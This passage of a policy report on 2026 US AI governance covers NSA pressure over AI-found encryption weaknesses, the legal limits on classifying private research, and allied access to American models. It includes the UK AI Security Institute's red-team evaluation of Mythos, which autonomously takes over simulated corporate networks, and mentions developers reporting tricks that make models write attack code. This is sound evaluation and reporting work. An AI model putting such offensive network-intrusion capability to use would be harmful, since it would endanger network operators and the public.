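Before Clayton's appointment, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that security agencies police themselves, and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress demanded disclosure and court review. Both criticisms also apply to the force. It oversees companies whose products the intelligence agencies use, and no statute requires it to explain its decisions.

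Putting the intelligence director in charge could also make it easier for the government to meet with the companies in private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires the government to open meetings of outside advisers to the public. It exempts advisory committees that the director's office sets up or uses, if the director finds that national security prevents them from complying. If Clayton's office convened the six companies as a formal advisory group, he could make that finding himself and close the meetings. The FTC has no comparable exemption.

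The conflict of loyalties would be sharpest over incident reports. If a developer reported a trick that makes its model write working attack code, a safety regulator would want every developer to know about it and block it. An intelligence agency might find that it also works on a Chinese model and prefer that few people know. The NSA already has a similar conflict when it tests models. Clayton's would be harder to manage because he coordinates several agencies that could use what companies report.

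Michael's position is even more awkward. He negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the memorandum against it. Now he is building the system through which the company is to report its own failures, while its legal challenge to the exclusion continues. A report that Claude had behaved unpredictably in a test could help the force prevent an accident, but also help the Pentagon argue that it was right about Anthropic. Companies would have more reason to report honestly to a civilian regulator with a separate legal staff and a rule against using incident reports in contract disputes.

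### The new Congress

From January 2027, the new Democratic majorities can call hearings and issue subpoenas. They may return to questions members asked in 2026 about the legal basis for the export-control order against Anthropic and about the secret testing framework.

Congress will find it harder to question the force as a whole because the intelligence committees oversee Clayton, often in closed session, while the armed services committees oversee Michael and the commerce committees oversee Ferguson. The White House may also resist giving Congress the advice the president received. Congress could still use the yearly intelligence bill to require public reports from Clayton or to restrict what his office spends on the force. The force's 120 days end less than six weeks after the new Congress convenes.

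## The NSA and AI research on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The methods that protect online banking and private messages depend on mathematical problems that, as far as the public knows, nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. In December 2026 the US government disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of those methods, and newspapers reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research. This dispute concerned a mathematical finding, whereas in earlier ones officials had tried to buy, test or withhold a finished model. The government has much less legal power over what private researchers discover and publish.

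The government was already replacing older encryption because a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break much of it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore published replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change and set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

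### What officials and companies announced

On December 2 the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the agency that protects civilian networks issued a joint statement. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use, but that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate release that day, the NSA described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat". The two assessments are compatible because a spy can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may still matter for a secret that has to last 20 years.

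The NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to list every place where a system relies on encryption, write the new standards into purchase contracts and plan to replace equipment that cannot be updated. The agency gave priority to firmware signatures, which a device uses to confirm that its basic software is genuine, because these may be impossible to change after purchase. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a January 1 deadline for national security systems was already approaching. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA also told operators to remove several common encryption methods that the government does not approve for these networks, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

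Eight large technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and that there was no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

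NIST, which sets encryption standards for everyone outside national security, said less than the NSA did. In its only statement, released late on December 3, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but did not name any affected method. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST did not link to the statement from its home page, and that the statement seems to address only research that Anthropic had already published.

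On November 30, Anthropic released four theoretical papers on the mathematics behind the new standards, after showing the results to the government and outside cryptographers. The cryptographers found the papers interesting but saw no threat to cryptography in use. Many people online confused the papers with the private findings, which are separate.

OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the source of the private findings in a joint statement on December 5. The companies say their researchers found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They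 did not mention a pause, and they argued against restricting American research, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) observes that the claim that the new standards are unaffected comes from the companies, and that NIST's statement doesn't show whether NIST has seen the private findings. The companies also sell AI models, so a statement about what their models can discover is partly advertising.

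### What newspapers reported

The New York Times reported on December 3, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research. The agency wanted a small, dedicated team to do any further work, coordinating closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA had itself reportedly spent months using AI to attack cryptographic standards, and closely guarded the results.

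Three days later, VandeHei published a longer history in Axios. By his account, private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company did so.

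Faisal also relays a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He may have been responding to the NSA or to his own concerns.

On December 8, according to Barrett, the NSA pushed back on reports that it had requested a pause, saying it was not slowing AI. This may conflict less with the reports than it seems to, since an official who had asked two companies to leave one branch of mathematics alone for a while could still honestly say that the agency was not slowing AI. The reports of the request rely on unnamed sources, whereas the companies have confirmed the discoveries, the consultations and the decision to withhold the methods.

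If the NSA did make the request, nobody has identified any legal authority for it, an end date or a way to contest it. The companies could have refused, but Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon exclusion in court, and in June the Commerce Department had shown that it could shut down two of Anthropic's models with a letter.

### The limits of classification

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The order forbids them to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. That exemption probably would not cover research on breaking codes, but officials normally still could not classify a private laboratory's results, because the government does not own or control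 them and did not produce or commission them.

If an Anthropic researcher uses the company's own model and computers to find a faster way to solve a problem that an encryption method depends on, the NSA can classify its notes of a meeting about the discovery, its own assessment and any tests it runs. It cannot make the researcher's original file a state secret by marking a copy of it as classified.

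Different rules apply if the company works for the government. Research under an NSA contract can be classified from the start, and employees who receive classified information must sign agreements to protect it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer surrender the earnings from a book he published without the agency's review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. Federal law also makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes.

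If the reported plan for a small team went ahead and the NSA paid the team or gave its members classified techniques to build on, the agency could legally classify much of what they discovered. A researcher who joined might lose the freedom to publish work that colleagues outside the team could still discuss. Soghoian understands that outside experts who know about the findings have sworn secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. Nobody has published the terms they accepted.

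The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers purely private work, but only through the patent system. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime and is renewable. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation, but may go to prison for disobeying. A company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. It would probably be unable to get one anyway, since American law does not allow patents on mathematical results as such.

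Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership rule. The Atomic Energy Act covers "restricted data" on weapon design and the production of nuclear material from the moment anyone creates it. Congress has never passed an equivalent for cryptography.

Export controls may cover some unpublished work. The Commerce Department's rules restrict certain technology for defeating encryption, so a company might need a licence before showing its findings to a foreign employee. The rules exempt fundamental research, but only if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for national-security reasons. A company that voluntarily agreed to withhold its results could therefore lose the exemption and give the government legal authority over the work that it did not have before.

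### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order that blocks material before it is published, and the First Amendment almost always rules such orders out. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

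In 1979, the government did persuade a federal judge in Wisconsin to temporarily bar the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act. Officials dropped the case that September, after another publication had printed similar information.

If a paper gave working instructions for breaking the encryption that banks use today, the government would have one of its strongest cases since then for blocking publication. A judge might conclude that thieves would empty accounts before anyone could replace the software. But the government would find it very difficult to prove its case, because the company could cite the NSA's own December 2 assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A paper that gave only a general result, or identified which methods had resisted attack, would be even harder to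 block.

A request to stay silent is a restraint only if it amounts to coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not threaten private companies with regulatory action to make them suppress someone else's speech. Anthropic could argue along similar lines if an official had tied its silence to its contracts or export licences. No report describes such a threat here, and neither company has complained of one.

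### Half a century of arguments with cryptographers

Until the 1970s, the NSA held most of the country's expertise in codes. That began to change when businesses needed encryption for electronic payments. In 1974, while designing what became the national Data Encryption Standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful general method for attacking ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered and published it around 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed this in 1994, explaining that disclosing the method would have weakened an American advantage over other countries.

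The IBM case resembles 2026 more closely than the better-known disputes do. A private company found a way to attack encryption, consulted the NSA and kept the method secret for about 16 years, apparently without any legal order. During that time, other designers who didn't know about the method produced ciphers that were vulnerable to it. One difference is that IBM knew the new national standard was protected, whereas the companies in 2026 found weaknesses in encryption that people were already using.

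The government dealt more formally with George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied with a colleague for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act that forbade him to disclose the invention, on penalty of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. His university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order that June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later attributed the order to a bureaucratic mistake.

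Davida had a document to show reporters, a named office to complain to and a university willing to fight for him. The researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic apparently have no such document to make public, and their employers agreed to the silence. Davida had invented a way to protect messages, so keeping it secret mainly denied good encryption to others. The 2026 findings could help an attacker, so officials have a better reason for caution than they did in Davida's case.

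After the Davida affair, Inman looked for an arrangement that academics might accept. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group that included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system. The NSA would invite authors to submit papers on cryptography before publication and would read them promptly. If it saw a danger, it would ask the author to change or delete material or delay publication, and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed.

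An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list supplied by the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee would only give advice, so the author could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought any such review would damage open research. Some researchers submitted papers, the NSA seldom objected, and the system fell out of use as the field grew.

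The request reported in 2026 also depends on consent, but it goes further. The 1981 system applied to finished papers, while a pause would stop researchers from finding out whether there is anything to publish. The 1981 system also had written procedures and an outside committee. Under the 2026 arrangement, as far as anyone knows, a company that thinks the NSA is being too cautious can only raise its objection with the NSA itself.

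In 1985 President Reagan tried to settle the wider question with National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish and share, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, officials should classify it rather than leave it unclassified and press the researchers to keep quiet.

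Later administrations kept the directive. Its text gives OpenAI and Anthropic little protection, because it distinguishes fundamental from proprietary research and applies mainly to federally funded research. Its principle still counts against an informal pause, which would keep the work from other scientists without classifying it.

The Bernstein litigation tested whether the government could require researchers to get a licence before publishing encryption work. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, as a paper and as source code. The export rules then treated encryption software as a munition, and the department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The next year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional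 prior restraint. The government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and she ruled against those too.

A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that applications had no firm deadline and that no court could review a refusal. But the full court decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling. Mark and Scher therefore treat the panel's opinion as persuasive but not binding. A different appeals court did hold in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

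If the government ordered a laboratory not to publish, Bernstein would be the closest precedent for a lawsuit. The panel's objections about discretion, deadlines and review would apply at least as strongly to an "is informed" letter. The case is less useful for the 2026 episode because the companies say they chose not to publish. It also involved a tool for protecting data, and judges may accept restrictions on instructions for breaking into data more readily.

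### Time to replace old encryption

The argument for delay starts from the premise that attackers can move faster than defenders. If someone published a practical way to break a common form of encryption, a skilled attacker might be able to use it within days. A bank would first have to find every place it used that encryption, including in products bought from others. Some devices would need new hardware. Even before the warning, the government's own timetable ran to 2035.

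Delay also reduces the risk of theft. A company that has found a weakness has to protect the finding, the model that found it and the conversations of everyone involved. A spy cannot steal the results of research the company has not yet done. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models, which suggests they take the risk of theft seriously.

Nuclear physics offers a precedent for voluntarily keeping research unpublished. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers from 1940 onward so that Nazi Germany could not use them. One paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the graphite paper may have delayed them by years.

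But building a bomb took uranium, factories and thousands of workers as well as knowledge, while an attack on encryption may need only a mathematical idea and some computers. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption separately, within the same few months. That suggests a third laboratory could do it too, and that secrecy might delay others by months rather than the 16 years IBM got. A few months would still be useful if defenders used them to replace their most important systems.

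All this makes a better case for delaying publication than for pausing research. A company that pauses its research won't learn how urgently the encryption needs replacing, or whether the new methods also have flaws. Delaying publication has risks too. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, announced that he had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", but could give no details. Soghoian worries that organisations working from such hints will rush to replace their encryption without planning and testing, and accidentally take important systems offline.

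### Goldwasser's argument for continuing

Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She calls responsible disclosure of discoveries that threaten working systems "essential", Reviery reports, but opposes slowing legitimate research because she thinks it will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Nobody can assume that the knowledge will stay in one country or a few companies. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she does not think the findings show current encryption failing, but wants defences that organisations can change more easily.

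The history of SHA-1, a once-common method for checking that nobody has altered a file, supports her. In 2005 three Chinese researchers published a theoretical attack on it. Nobody carried out a practical one until 2017, so the open warning gave the industry 12 years to replace SHA-1, and some companies were still late. If the researchers had kept the result to themselves, or given it only to their own government, everyone else would have trusted SHA-1 for longer.

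Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cite her, have a larger commercial interest in avoiding limits on their research. Her argument does not depend on either interest. It is weaker when an attack would work immediately, because publishing it would help criminals long before it helped anyone defend themselves. She wants careful disclosure in such cases.

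The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of independent cryptographers who had reviewed Anthropic's published papers, wanted more openness than the companies have offered. On November 30 it urged AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. The group was writing about the published work, before the December statements, but the same approach could help here. Engineers could use a record of failed attacks to judge which methods deserve confidence, without anyone being given a working attack.

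### Comparison with software flaws

Security researchers already handle dangerous discoveries through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one.

| | Ordinary software flaw | The 2026 encryption findings |
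|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The maker of the software | The US government |
| Who can repair it | The maker, with an update | Everyone who uses the affected method, by replacing it |
| Deadline for publication | Often 90 days | None announced |
| Control over publication | The finder, even if the maker objects | The companies, in consultation with the government |
| What the public learns | The product, the repair and usually the flaw | That weaknesses exist and that users should move to new standards |

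A 90-day deadline would make little sense for a flaw in the mathematics of encryption, because no single company can fix it. But a deadline also stops companies from ignoring an embarrassing report, since the finder will eventually publish. Without any deadline, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are protecting users during the changeover or the government just wants the information kept secret.

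That suspicion arises from the NSA's double role, since a spy agency, unlike a software maker, may have a use for an unrepaired flaw. Under the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, but there is no public evidence either way.

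The companies could set a date themselves without revealing any method. They might promise to give the full findings to a panel of independent cryptographers within three months, and to publish once an agreed share of critical systems had switched to the new standards. Meanwhile, the panel could check the claim that those standards are safe, which the public currently has to take on trust.

### Proposals to classify AI research

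Some researchers want the government to have formal power to control dangerous discoveries. Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which Congress would let designated agencies classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done by private companies and universities. Anyone who published classified research would face the same penalties as for publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher would combine this scheme with a system for approving models before release, reasoning that a ban on releasing a dangerous model does little if its developer has already explained how to build one.

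Those who cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent note that no non-state group is widely reported to have acquired a nuclear weapon, but they concede that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. The difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium probably mattered more. Algorithms don't depend on a similarly scarce material, although training a frontier model still requires expensive chips.

The Constitution is a larger obstacle to restricting AI research than to restricting the release of models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights, so a rule on releasing weights might survive if it had clear standards, short deadlines and access to a court. They regard a ban on publishing research as a classic prior restraint, which would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Academic research has the firmest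 protection, and they expect courts to protect commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

A paper describing a working attack on the banking system might meet that test. Most AI research would not, because its dangers depend on what other people later build with it. A general method for making models better at mathematics could lead to new attacks on encryption or to new medicines. Officials would have to predict which it would lead to before anyone had used it, and then convince a judge that the harm was immediate.

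A statute would also have to define the forbidden subject. "Atomic weapons" is a fairly narrow category, but mathematics that might weaken encryption overlaps with ordinary number theory. A researcher may not know that a result is dangerous until they have proved it. Under a rule like the one for nuclear data, the result would be secret as soon as it was proved, and the researcher might break the law by asking a colleague abroad to check the proof.

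## Allied governments and access to American models

Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI models. An allied government that wants to test one or use it to defend its networks therefore depends on an American company and on officials in Washington. In 2026, Britain's testers had early access to Anthropic's Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency was still setting up its access that summer. When Anthropic released a newer version in September, neither got it at first.

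### A civilian institute with intelligence partners

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute and the Home Office also started a joint team on criminal misuse of AI. The institute agreed to work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

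The AI Security Institute remains a civilian body. On its website, it calls itself a directorate of the science department, which the government has since merged into a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade.

Developers voluntarily give the UK's AI Security Institute their models before release. In an earlier response to Parliament, the government promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a statutory footing for the institute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Sixteen months later, the institute still had no statutory powers. It can offer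 developers free, expert testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

In 2024 the institute said it would publish some of its results but keep its detailed methods confidential, to prevent anyone from preparing a model for the tests. It also withholds commercial secrets and information that bears on national security. Its testing software, Inspect, is open source, and several other countries' institutes use it.

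Members of Parliament have found the institute harder to reach. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) published a complaint to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date he then offered fell during a parliamentary recess.

### What the institute found in Mythos

Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute early access to Mythos Preview, the version it announced on April 7, 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

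Such challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a practice network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

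Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle that equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

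Both networks were easier targets than a well-run bank's, because they had no active defenders or defensive software and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, though, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

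The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute has run the same kinds of test since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. Outsiders can see what the institute measured and judge how far to trust it, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified benchmark.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU agency that advises member states on cybersecurity and helps them respond to attacks, had no access to Mythos in April, when most of Anthropic's partners were American. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that Anthropic declined an invitation that spring to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. IAPP also reported that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, had written to the European Commission offering access to OpenAI's new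 model.

Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on May 29 and then invited ENISA to use Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. But the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and ENISA still had no active access in early June, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. It was also unclear how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos (heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). A company that monitors its model for misuse may see which weaknesses a European agency is looking for and in whose network.

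In September a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA got access to Mythos 5 after a three-month delay, and did not get version 5.1, which was already out (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). The American export order accounts for at most 18 days of that delay. The rest probably had more to do with negotiating the terms of access.

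Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses. Britain has no equivalent power. The Commission's power covers models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that it could be used to get a model that the developer supplies only to chosen partners.

In South Korea, the private telecommunications company whose suspected links to China alarmed American officials in June had reportedly received access to Mythos. The officials saw it as an example of what can go wrong when an ally's private sector gets access to a model.

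### The shutdown and the summit at Evian

Allied users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, when Anthropic switched both off for everyone. British testers could still use older models such as Mythos Preview, which the Commerce Department's order did not cover, but they would have needed a licence for the two new ones.

The partial clearance of June 26 did little for allied governments because it covered only listed American organisations and their staff. A French engineer at one of these organisations could use Mythos 5 again, but the French government's cybersecurity staff could not.

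G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* explains that they were used to American controls on chips, but this order worried them more because it also stopped nationals of close partners from using a finished product. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Euronews (2026) reported that the order came just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supplies of chips and critical minerals. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe."

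French President Emmanuel Macron appealed to Trump for access, according to Newsday, and discussed options with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. At a working lunch with technology executives on June 17, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that American and European financial systems are interconnected, so both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models (The National, 2026). The White House answered in general terms that it had "an open line of communication with our allies", The Jerusalem Post reported.

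The summit's main idea was to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to American models, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. A partner country's government would have to vouch for the hospitals and power companies that use the model, while under company partnerships a German bank might have Mythos when the German government does not. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the idea as a compromise between American control and European pressure.

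Canada and Japan, also G7 members, would have gained from such a deal. Both have AI safety institutes, but neither has a developer that rivals the leading American ones. Their citizens regained access to Fable on July 1, along with everyone else, but wider access to Mythos 5 still depended on talks between Anthropic and the US government. In September Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so whatever the leaders agreed at Evian did not guarantee allies access to the newest model.

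Britain's House of Commons science committee warned in July that the country's scientists could lose access to important technologies "at a whim", and asked for an overall plan for technological sovereignty (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026)). MLex reported that the committee saw the American restrictions as showing that even allies could cut Britain off.

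Allies had begun spending on their own AI well before June. In 2025 the EU planned €20 billion for very large computing centres, South Korea picked five teams to build national models, and Britain announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. Canada had set aside about C$2 billion for computing in 2024. The shutdown strengthened the case for these programmes, but none is likely to replace Claude soon, and British ministers had not promised that theirs would. The technology secretary said in an April speech, reported in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, that sovereignty did not mean going it alone and that Britain should make itself indispensable to others.

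### Telling allies from adversaries

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order made no exception for any country, so a British official needed the same licence as a Russian one. This may be because the order was rushed. Export-control decisions usually involve the State Department, which manages alliances, but this one went through no interagency review.

American export rules already distinguish between countries. One licence exception lets exporters send many sensitive goods to more than 30 friendly countries without applying each time, provided the recipient gives written assurances. President Biden's rescinded rule on model weights would have exempted most transfers to companies based in 18 allied countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia. Poland and several other EU members resented being left out. Any list of allies causes such resentment, but Lutnick could have used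 an existing list.

An exemption for allies would have helped Mythos 5 much more than Fable. Lutnick could have named the foreign organisations he trusted with Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of Fable's users, so it would have had to switch Fable off even with an exemption by citizenship. To keep Fable running, Commerce would have had to accept a weaker check, such as the country of the user's payment card, which a determined spy could get around.

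Intelligence agencies share documents under stricter rules. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, have shared signals intelligence since the years after the Second World War. An American agency can mark a document as releasable to some or all of the other four, whose cleared staff handle it on approved systems. They may not pass it on without permission from the agency that produced it. Officials could treat early access to a model the same way. Named testers at AISI would use the model on a secure network, and no one could share the results without American consent.

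This would suit government testers but not the hospitals, banks and water companies that defenders most want to protect, since few of their engineers have security clearances. It would also leave out France, Germany and Japan. The United States could use its separate agreements on protecting classified information with many other allies and the EU for the same purpose, though these were written for secrets that governments exchange rather than for a commercial product. Britain's institute would also no longer be free to publish results like those on Mythos Preview.

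### Washington asks to go first

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

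Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. The administration then dropped its request, and developers could again give the institute early access without upsetting the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph of October 11. The restriction ended 17 days after Politico's report. As with GPT-5.6 in June, the administration only had to ask companies that had reasons to keep the White House happy.

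A British law on access would have had limited use. Parliament could forbid a developer to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but it could not make the White House agree to the test. The developer would probably have delayed the British release, leaving British users to wait for White House approval too.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want the institute to rely less on seeing models before release and to do more work that needs no American permission, such as helping British testing firms meet a common standard and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. This would make the institute harder to sideline. But if it saw models only after release, it could not warn developers in time for them to make changes first.

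### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on November 30, 2026, three days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had enabled. He told a committee of senior MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also read from a letter in which AISI, while stressing its uncertainty, warned that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He published the letter that day.

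Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

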